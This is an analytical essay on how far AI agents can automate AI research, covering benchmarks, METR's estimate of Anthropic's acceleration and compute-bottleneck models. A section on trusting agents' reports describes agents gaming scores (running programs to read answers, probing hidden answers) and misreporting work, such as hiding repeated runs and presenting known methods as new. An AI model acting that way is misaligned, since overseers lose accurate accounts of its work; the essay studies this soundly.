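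More worryingly, the methods worked less well elsewhere. The best one recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics problems but only 0.47 on coding. The second best recovered 0.75 on mathematics and made the model worse at coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's normal training system, the score rose by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect their simple set-up was part of the reason. They had also picked a problem that was unusually easy to automate, because it had a single objective score.

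*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) dealt with some of these weaknesses. The researchers asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. The agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks for each behaviour, but the researchers hid another benchmark from them. The agents' leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large, though none had more than about 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model has.

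The best methods closed 96% of the gap to a perfect score for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how people score it, but only 26% for flattery. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after six hours. But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents tested methods one after another, often more than 150 for a single behaviour. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result mainly as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

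### Rediscovering a human invention

Epoch AI's InnovationEval sets a higher standard by asking agents for a new method of post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) compared the agents' results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique that has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had to beat a strong existing method using 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one AI chip for 3,000 hours.

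Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of training time and counted only the gain from Sol's method, the figure fell to 15%. Sol seems to have achieved this gain by reusing methods that people had already published.

The result fits OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which rated Sol as highly capable in cybersecurity and biology, but not in AI self-improvement.

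The agents had trouble thinking of an idea, and they also had trouble making a known one work. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and showed signs of remembering it. Astra got the highest score in the evaluation with a method based on a partial copy of SDPO, but it fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short, even when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the paper.

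InnovationEval compares agents with a single human success. Researchers publish the ideas that worked, and many good teams would probably fail to find something as useful as SDPO in 3,000 GPU-hours. No human teams attempted the same task, so we can't tell from a score of 15% how far the agents are from an ordinary researcher. But two of the best models of mid-2026 couldn't reliably produce an advance of this size when asked for one. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have, and they plan to repeat the test on more innovations.

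### Questions without a score

Kapoor's team removed the automatic score from its tests as well. The agents got only a research question and had to decide what would count as evidence. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model learned from. The people who had written unpublished papers on these questions gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

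The agents began well, handling the engineering and coming up with hypotheses much like the human authors' own. Most of the collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to hit technical errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents began to struggle when they had to interpret their results. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, got no positive results, and concluded that the ideas were wrong. One reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". The authors had spent months working on the same questions, which may have made them stricter judges, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports similar failures when the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software.

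The agents could also ask AI reviewers for criticism, and the AI reviewers found many of the faults that human reviewers later found. Across fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of running the better experiments they needed. They also gave serious faults about as much weight as minor ones.

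This could help automate research, because a model that recognizes bad research could be used to train another to do better. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the AI reviewers can tell good work from bad or would reject any paper.

A few AI-written papers have passed peer review. The company Sakana submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Peer review at AI conferences is so erratic that passing it doesn't prove much. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they were reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each weak paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has an 89% chance of getting at least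 one accepted.

### Can people trust what the agents report?

A researcher who delegates a project needs an accurate account of what happened, and in InnovationEval neither Fable 5 nor Sol gave one. When their methods stopped improving, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote while working that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its final report mentioned them only in passing. Sol's report left them out. Both reports also made existing methods sound new.

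The agents in the weak-supervision project found other ways to cheat:

- On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher altogether.
- On coding problems, agents ran the programs they were supposed to assess and read off the result.
- Some worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose.

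Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and agents found new ones after the team tried to block them. The team had to detect and disqualify the entries that used them.

Agents don't always cheat. Kapoor's team read the logs of its two projects and found no significant cases of agents hiding or misrepresenting results. The agents dropped exciting claims when the data didn't support them. Chen's team found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, after requiring agents to describe each method before seeing its score and having a model check the code. That figure includes only detected cheating, and the model that checked the code was the same one that did the research.

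The differences probably depend on the incentives as well as the model. An agent told to raise a score can cheat to do it, while an agent writing a paper on an open question has no score to raise. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tasks with automatic scores, which fits this explanation. If it is correct, people most need to check agents' work on the tests where agents do best, and each hour of checking reduces the time that automation saves.

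Some false reports are honest mistakes. In a pilot experiment for Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

### Choosing the next step

Astra's mistake was one of judgement, which Anthropic has tried to measure directly. In its test on 129 research detours, Claude's win rate against the researcher rose from 51% to 64%. The standard error on each figure is about four percentage points, so the improvement is probably real.

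The sample favours the model because it contains only the researcher's mistakes, so even a model with no better judgement than the researcher would win most comparisons. In Anthropic's two samples, the model won 64% of the time on detours and 20% on good decisions. At those rates, it would match the researcher overall only if roughly 68% of the researcher's decisions were detours. Skilled researchers surely take fewer detours than that, although many ordinary decisions fall between the two samples.

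A further weakness is that the judge was another copy of Claude, so it may have favoured suggestions similar to those it would have made. It also had a record of how the session went after the researcher's choice, but nobody tried the model's suggestion, which might also have led to a detour.

Even a perfect version of this test would cover only part of research taste, since it leaves out choosing which investigations to start. But good taste may matter less when experiments are quick and need little compute. Anthropic suggests that agents could make up for poor taste by trying a huge number of ideas, as they seem to have done in the weak-supervision project. That would be much harder if each idea took a week on thousands of chips.

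### Why whole work scores lower

AI agents score lower when people judge everything they hand in. In 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but reviewers found none of it ready to merge. Code that worked often lacked documentation or tests of its own, or was hard to maintain.

Newer models do much better, but the standard is still hard to meet. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades code changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in a comparison that Anthropic published in November. An older model had already scored 93.9% on SWE-bench, where code only has to pass tests. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the gap between these scores doesn't precisely measure the effect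 of stricter grading.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each of a project's 20 requirements. If failures are independent, the agent will meet all 20 only 36% of the time, but it will pass an automatic test that covers five of them 77% of the time. In practice, failures tend to occur together, which makes the gap smaller, but the requirements that tests leave out are often the hardest.

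*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards Epoch uses for employees. The top models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but a manager would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. The models were good at suggesting research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

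An AI with a low whole-work score can still save time. If writing a draft takes a person a day and correcting the AI's draft takes an hour, even a rejected draft saves most of the day. Progress can also be sudden, because a task stops needing a person once the AI no longer makes errors that need fixing. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from their test because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch AI has partly automated that step.

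Results also depend on who grades the work. In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. But Anthropic used another Claude to judge success. An AI judge can look for signs that a user had to step in, but it may miss faults that the user also missed.

### Why two of the tests disagree

Agents seem far ahead of human researchers in the weak-supervision project but far behind them in InnovationEval. Progress in AI can't explain the difference, because the more successful agents used an older model. Automatic scoring alone can't explain it either, because agents had a number to improve in both tests.

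Much of the difference in results comes from what the agents were compared with. Anthropic's agents competed with two people who had a week to tune old methods, while Epoch AI's competed with SDPO, a published invention. If two people had spent a week trying to match SDPO, they might have done no better than Sol. The weak-supervision problem also had far more room for improvement, because existing methods recovered less than a quarter of the gap. In InnovationEval, the agents started with a strong method that researchers had already refined.

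The agents also had very different chances to learn by trial and error. Each training run in the weak-supervision project took less than two hours on a small model, and nine agents shared what they learned. InnovationEval's budget was large, but it would have covered only 60 ideas if each took 50 GPU-hours to test properly.

The graders also had different criteria for success. In the weak-supervision project, any method that raised the score could succeed, including a combination of known techniques. Epoch AI wanted a new technique, and discounted gains from lucky repeats and slower training. When Anthropic ran a similarly strict test of whether the agents' method would help on Claude Sonnet 4, it found no clear gain either.

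The two results are compatible. Agents can search better than people when trials are cheap to run, the score is reliable and nobody has searched thoroughly before, but they are much weaker at improving methods that experts have already refined. AI companies have both kinds of problem. Training a new safety behaviour into a model may resemble Anthropic's test, while improving the company's main training method is closer to Epoch AI's. We don't yet know which kind matters more for the pace of progress, so it is unclear how much weight forecasters should give each result.

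### A test that would decide it

A better test would give the same projects to agents and to human teams, with the same total budget for staff, AI models and computing. The organisers would choose the projects at random from those that researchers were about to start, because a sample of published successes leaves out the failures. They would also run the test at several budgets, perhaps enough for a day, a week and a month of work, to find out whether people still overtake agents when both have more time.

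Experts would then judge the results without knowing who produced them. Somebody would have to rewrite all the reports in the same style, since agents' writing is easy to recognize. An independent team would repeat the main experiment on a larger model, which would catch lucky scores and methods that don't transfer. A project would count as a success if the finding held up and the experts would build on it.

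Two projects are far too few to compare the success rates of people and agents. If people succeeded 40% of the time and agents 20%, the organisers would need about 80 projects on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each project took two researchers a month, the human side would take more than 13 person-years. An AI company could avoid most of this extra work by using projects its staff were going to do anyway, but outsiders would need to choose the sample and check the results.

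In half of the projects, the agents would be given a research question. In the other half, they would be given only a broad goal, such as making a model better at long tasks, and would have to choose their own question. If the agents matched people only when given the question, a company could hand over most of its research but would still need people to direct it. If they also matched people at choosing what to study, on projects lasting a month, that would remove the main technical objection to forecasts that AI will automate research within the next few years.

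## How much AI has already sped up research inside AI companies

AI can speed up research long before it can carry out a whole project, as long as people do the parts it can't. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published figures on this speedup, but most of the figures measure code, hours or opinions rather than progress. The best evidence about progress comes from an outside investigation of one company, and most of its data isn't public.

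### More code

Anthropic's best-known figure is that its typical engineer merges eight times as much code as before, but the baseline is a little unclear. Anthropic reports an eightfold increase from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 in one place, and an eightfold increase over the 2021–2025 level in another. Output per engineer was flat until 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so the two comparisons can't both give exactly eight.

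That discrepancy matters much less than what the extra code was worth. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic says the work wouldn't otherwise have been done, presumably because it wasn't worth four years of anyone's time. When code takes less effort to produce, people sensibly use more of it on jobs they used to skip, so the average line is worth less.

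The code doesn't seem to have got worse. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026. Anthropic also ran an automated Claude reviewer over past changes to its codebase and found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. So the engineers are probably getting much more done, but we can't work out from the number of lines of code how much faster the models are improving.

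### What the researchers report

Surveys are a little more accurate than measures of code output because researchers can discount code that didn't matter. The Anthropic poll behind the fourfold estimate asked only about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which excludes extra work like the 800 fixes. Respondents still had to imagine how they would have worked without AI.

People may be bad at making such estimates. In May, METR (2026) criticised a different staff survey, which Anthropic had used in its February risk report. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the level of risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. It also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

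METR's 2025 trial with programmers suggests how large the error could be. The programmers thought AI had cut their time by 20% when it had actually added 19%, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's researchers did the same in March, their reported fourfold uplift was really about 2.7-fold. That would be a serious error, but most of the reported uplift would still be real.

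In November, Cotra wrote that Anthropic's staff were informally reporting about a twelvefold uplift from the company's internal models, roughly three times the figure from the March poll. The two figures are hard to compare because the November one didn't come from a similar poll.

### Work that AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from start to finish, given a high-level prompt and human supervision. This is almost the same as level 4 on Epoch AI's scale.

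If Claude took over 26% of the work completely and helped with nothing else, a team would have only 1.35 times as much labour as before (1/(1 − 0.26)). Any larger uplift must come mainly from work that Claude helps with but doesn't lead. The 26% is therefore a poor guide to how much faster the research is going, though it is useful for judging how closely people still supervise it.

It may also be a poor guide to the future. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating it fully by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones.

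OpenAI's main figure for its researchers' use of agents is 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Agents can spend days on dead ends, so this doesn't make the organisation as productive as one nearly seven times its size. If half of the agents' effort is wasted and the other half is worth half as much as a person's, the 5.7 agent workdays add about 1.4 human workdays, raising output to 2.4 times what people would produce alone. The real figure would be lower, because people have to supervise the agents and stepped in during more than half of even the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

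OpenAI both set the research-intern milestone and judged that it had reached it in September. The claim is believable because the definition is modest and METR has since found that GPT-6 Astra can do week-long tasks. But such an intern would not speed up a company's research if specifying and checking its tasks took as long as doing them.

### Trials with and without AI

A controlled trial avoids much of this guesswork. METR ran the best-known one in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for about five years on average. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when it was allowed, with a confidence interval of about 2% to 39%.

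The result is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own productivity, but much weaker evidence about AI companies in 2026. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are much less capable than current models. They also knew their projects so well that AI could help them less, and they were maintaining software rather than doing AI research.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the newcomers an estimated 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero.

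In February 2026, METR reported that trials measuring how much AI speeds up software developers had become hard to run. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. AI would probably have helped most with those tasks, so the trial likely underestimated the speedup. Developers had also started running several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

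METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier, but it couldn't say by how much, and decided to redesign the experiment. Such experiments get harder to run as AI improves, because if AI made people ten times as fast, hardly anyone would volunteer to do half of their work without it.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

A trial of this kind measures how quickly people finish tasks, but forecasters want to know how quickly the models improve. METR tried to measure that improvement directly in its assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It didn't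 have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

METR started with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 23 months.

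That interval doesn't include uncertainty about how best to do the analysis. When METR tried other reasonable choices, it got results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

METR then considered the index with its other evidence, most of it now redacted, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. It said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared this view, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

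The finding covers only well-specified tasks, and many of Anthropic's benchmarks are nearly saturated. News reports tended to leave out the first limit. For example, the Associated Press's *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened by saying that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR doesn't know how well its finding applies to messier work.

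METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speed-up. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for 80% of the extra speed. That estimate applied only to the time of the investigation, and METR thought other factors had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025.

The two uncertainties compound. If Anthropic's pace has risen by a factor of 1.4 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.3. If the pace has risen by a factor of 2.9, the same 80% share means AI has raised it by a factor of about 2.5. METR's public evidence is therefore compatible with anything from a useful boost to a drastic change in how fast AI develops.

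Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows these questions closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The finding doesn't depend on AI working alone. METR reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

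### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected METR's conclusions. It also published a table of the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

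Despite these redactions, readers can still examine the rise in AECI scores and argue about it, as several have. Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted report, notes that Anthropic removed METR's reasons for thinking AI was the main cause, which makes that claim hard to check. METR's conclusion that nothing obvious would stop further acceleration is just as hard to check.

Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the matter either. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were still very uncertain about it.

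METR also disclosed that it took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models for the project. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR said that midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. It also noted that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. The only outside group to see the evidence therefore had reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic, though nothing here suggests that METR invented its result.

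Readers seem to learn more when an outsider can see the private version of Anthropic's risk report. In the public version, from August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had produced a significant speed-up, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

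The difference between a speedup of 1.97 and one of 2 is far too small to measure, but Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra thinks it has already met.

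METR's figure doesn't prove that Cotra is right, though she may be. The policy requires progress to be twice as fast as in the fastest extended period before AI contributed much, but METR compared recent progress with the average rate over 19 months. If Anthropic's progress in its fastest period was 20% faster than that average, METR's 1.9-fold speedup would be about 1.6-fold by the policy's measure.

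### Could something else explain it?

Critics have mostly accepted that Anthropic's models are improving faster but questioned the explanation. The most detailed alternative is in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running forum thread that later discussed METR's report. In 2024, the best score on the public Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast, because OpenAI's models started improving faster around the time it introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. The rate of improvement in Anthropic's models also doubled, but not until late 2025.

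On this account, each company has had one speed-up of about the same size, and Anthropic's came later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI agents, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough to cause it. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's should be explained differently, when large-scale reinforcement learning could account for both.

This is a good explanation of how the acceleration began, and METR also thinks AI was only part of the cause in late 2025. It fits less well with Anthropic's release of a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as early as February 2025, although the company may have scaled up that kind of training only later. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't rule out this explanation, because a company can move compute from one kind of training to another without its total growing any faster.

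OpenAI's results offer a rough test of whether coding agents now double the pace of progress. OpenAI has these agents too, so it should have sped up a second time if the claim is right. nostalgebraist sees no second speed-up in the public data and thinks Anthropic is now moving faster. But OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the index in November, which would be surprising if OpenAI were still improving at its old rate while Anthropic improved faster. A single tie isn't enough to establish whether OpenAI sped up again.

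Other critics focus on the shape of the curve. One, dprkay, proposed a jump at Mythos followed by a more modest acceleration. This still requires some change in slope, and dprkay credits METR with ruling out a jump alone. Mowshowitz says the scores of public models alone could be consistent with a single jump, but that adding the scores of unreleased internal models makes that explanation untenable and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

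Anthropic's researchers may also have had more compute for experiments, which Tadepalli considers a likely driver. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but its published conclusion doesn't mention compute for experiments.

The speed-up matters even if AI did little to cause it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that if AI didn't add much labour, progress must have become easier to make with the labour and compute Anthropic already had. This would make him more confident that later AI systems could speed up progress a great deal once they did add labour.

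### Google DeepMind found no speed-up

A month before METR published its assessment, Google DeepMind reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own AI R&D. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capability had risen steadily. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and more organizational investment.

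Counts of AI-written code are an unreliable measure of how much AI speeds up work. AI writes most of the code at both companies, yet one appears to have doubled its pace and the other reports no change.

The two findings are compatible because they are about different companies. Anthropic may have adopted agents earlier than Google, organized its research around them more completely, or had better agents. Anthropic's earlier pace may also have been unusually slow, which METR gives as one reason its own estimate could be too high. In that case, part of Anthropic's acceleration would be recovery from a slow period that Google never had.

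The two findings are also less precise than they sound. Suppose a company's index normally rises by 14 points a year, and the company tests six models spread evenly over the year, each scoring about two points above or below the trend by chance. The standard error on the year's growth rate would be about 2.4 points. A doubling would add 14 points and be easy to detect, but a 30% speed-up would add only 4.2 points, less than two standard errors. Google's index could therefore look steady even if progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3, which METR wouldn't have been surprised to find at Anthropic.

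Some of the remaining difference may come from how Google DeepMind and METR explained the faster progress. Both Google DeepMind and Anthropic had models that scored above the old trend. Google DeepMind attributed its models' scores to compute and investment, while METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Both explanations may be correct, but neither Google DeepMind nor METR has published enough for others to check. Google DeepMind also assessed itself, while METR is independent of Anthropic.

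Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, seemed to contradict the company's report in November. In an interview described in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. By this he meant AI helping to build its successors, a looser definition than AI building them itself.

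AI could be a major factor in Google's gains without having increased their pace, if it supplies the extra effort needed to keep progress steady as improvements get harder to find. Things may also have changed between October and late November, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely. For now, the October finding is the better guide to Google's pace, because the company's measured trend is stronger evidence than an interview without numbers.

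### What would settle it

Two measurements would resolve most of this disagreement, and an AI company could make both without giving up AI for a year.

AI companies could measure their pace of progress without relying on nearly saturated benchmarks, because they presumably keep the code and data they used for earlier models. Every three months, a company could train a medium-sized model with its latest methods and a fixed amount of compute, then find out how much compute its methods from 2024, 2025 and early 2026 would need to reach the same score on new, private tests. The result would show how quickly the company's methods were improving, apart from any growth in its training compute. Because models trained with the old methods would take the same new tests, Anthropic could also check whether its progress before October 2025 really was unusually slow.

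The other would measure how much of the improvement AI causes. Whenever the company had a new internal model, it could give half of its research teams, chosen at random, access eight weeks before the others. The remaining teams would keep the previous model, so nobody would have to work without AI, a requirement that made METR's second trial so difficult. The company would randomize whole teams because colleagues share code. It would then count the improvements each team added to the company's training methods, weighted by how much compute they saved. The people judging the improvements wouldn't know which model the team had used.

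The results would be noisy, because a few teams make most of the big discoveries. If the standard deviation between teams was as large as the average team's output, a trial with 30 teams on each side could reliably detect only a difference of about 70% or more. Combining four such trials would lower this threshold to about 36%. Eight weeks may also be too short for the most ambitious projects, so the company would have to keep tracking the teams' projects after the trial ended.

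Each trial would compare a new model only with the one before it, but the gains can be multiplied together. If three new models in a row each raised output by 30%, output would be 2.2 times what it was before the first of them. An outside group such as METR would need to see all the data, and the company would have to agree beforehand to publish the final ratios. It could publish them without revealing which methods had worked.

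METR's explanation would be right if Anthropic's methods were improving much faster than in 2024 and teams with newer models consistently found more of the improvements. If the methods had improved faster since late 2025 but newer models made little difference to what the teams found, nostalgebraist's explanation would be more likely. In that case, forecasters would have much less reason to expect the pace to keep rising. Running the same trials at Google would show whether AI helps its researchers less than it helps Anthropic's, or helps them just as much but only enough to keep progress steady.

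## Does compute limit what automated researchers can achieve?

An AI company that replaced all its researchers with software could still have to wait for its experiments. Testing a new way to train models takes chips, and the automated researchers also need chips to run on. How much this matters to forecasters who model AI timelines depends on how far they think extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, and how quickly they think the good ideas run out.

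### The cost of unautomated work

METR's expression for effective labour, L/(1 − f), leaves out the time the AI's own part takes. A fuller version of Amdahl's law includes it. If AI does a share f of the work, s times as fast as people would, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and AI can do 80 days' worth of that work ten times as fast. Those 80 days shrink to eight and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI would leave 20 days of human work, so the project could go at most five times as fast.

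Once AI is this fast, giving it more tasks helps much more than making it faster still. An AI that did 80% of the work a hundred times as fast would speed up the project by a factor of 4.8, compared with 6.9 for an AI that did 95% of the work only ten times as fast.

The formula gives a slightly pessimistic estimate because it assumes the project never changes. If code becomes easy to produce while reviewers stay scarce, a sensible company will choose projects that need a lot of code and little review.

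### Combining researchers and chips

A company can deal with slow experiments by buying more chips, or by planning so carefully that it needs fewer experiments. Economists describe such trade-offs with a constant-elasticity formula:

Y = (w × L^ρ + (1 − w) × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is research output, L is labour (human and AI), C is compute for experiments, and w is the weight on labour. Y, L and C all equal 1 today. The exponent ρ sets how easily labour and compute can replace each other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas, L^w × C^(1 − w), in which each can partly replace the other. When ρ is below zero, they are complements, so increasing one adds little output unless the other also increases.

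Suppose labour and compute have equal weights, and AI multiplies labour by ten while compute stays fixed. Under Cobb–Douglas, output rises by a factor of 10^0.5, or 3.2. With ρ at −1, it rises by a factor of 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5), or 1.8. Even unlimited labour would only remove the first term in that sum, so output could at most double.

| Exponent ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
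|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb–Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The middle row roughly matches an example in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. With ρ at −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by at most about 30 times, which is still a very large gain.

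The table also shows why the question is hard to settle from experience. With ten times the labour, the top two rows differ by only about an eighth, which is less than the error in most estimates of uplift. The difference is enormous when labour is practically unlimited, but no company has had that much labour.

### When progress speeds up on fixed compute

More research output doesn't guarantee faster progress, because improvements get harder to find. Most of the models use an equation that the economist Charles Jones developed for technology in general:

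rate of improvement in S = R^λ × S^(1 − β)

S is software efficiency and R is research effort. When λ is below 1, researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. When β is above zero, each improvement makes the next proportional gain harder.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and experiments never run short. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so R grows in proportion to S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λ − β), so it rises over time only if λ exceeds β. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* states this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the *return to software research*.

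If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5 and each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. Even in the first case, progress would slow as software approached the limits of what any algorithm can do.

The condition is stricter when experiments are scarce. In a Cobb–Douglas model, extra labour raises research effort only in proportion to labour's weight, w, so w × r must exceed 1. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, labour has one-third, and r must exceed 3.

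If labour and compute are complements, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort, and a high r doesn't remove it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that progress could then keep accelerating only if each discovery made further proportional gains easier. They consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have started an explosion without AI.

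### Kwa's model

Thomas Kwa of METR combined several of these pieces in the February 2026 model that gives 99% automation of AI R&D in about 2032. He wrote it as a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters instead of 33. In METR's notation, it has two equations:

rate of improvement in S = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1/(1 + (E/(C × S))^v)

L is now human labour only, and α and ζ are the exponents on labour and compute. C × S is effective compute, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks in AI R&D, and v is how quickly the automated share rises after that. The equations form a loop in which better software raises the automated share, people concentrate on the remaining tasks, and research speeds up.

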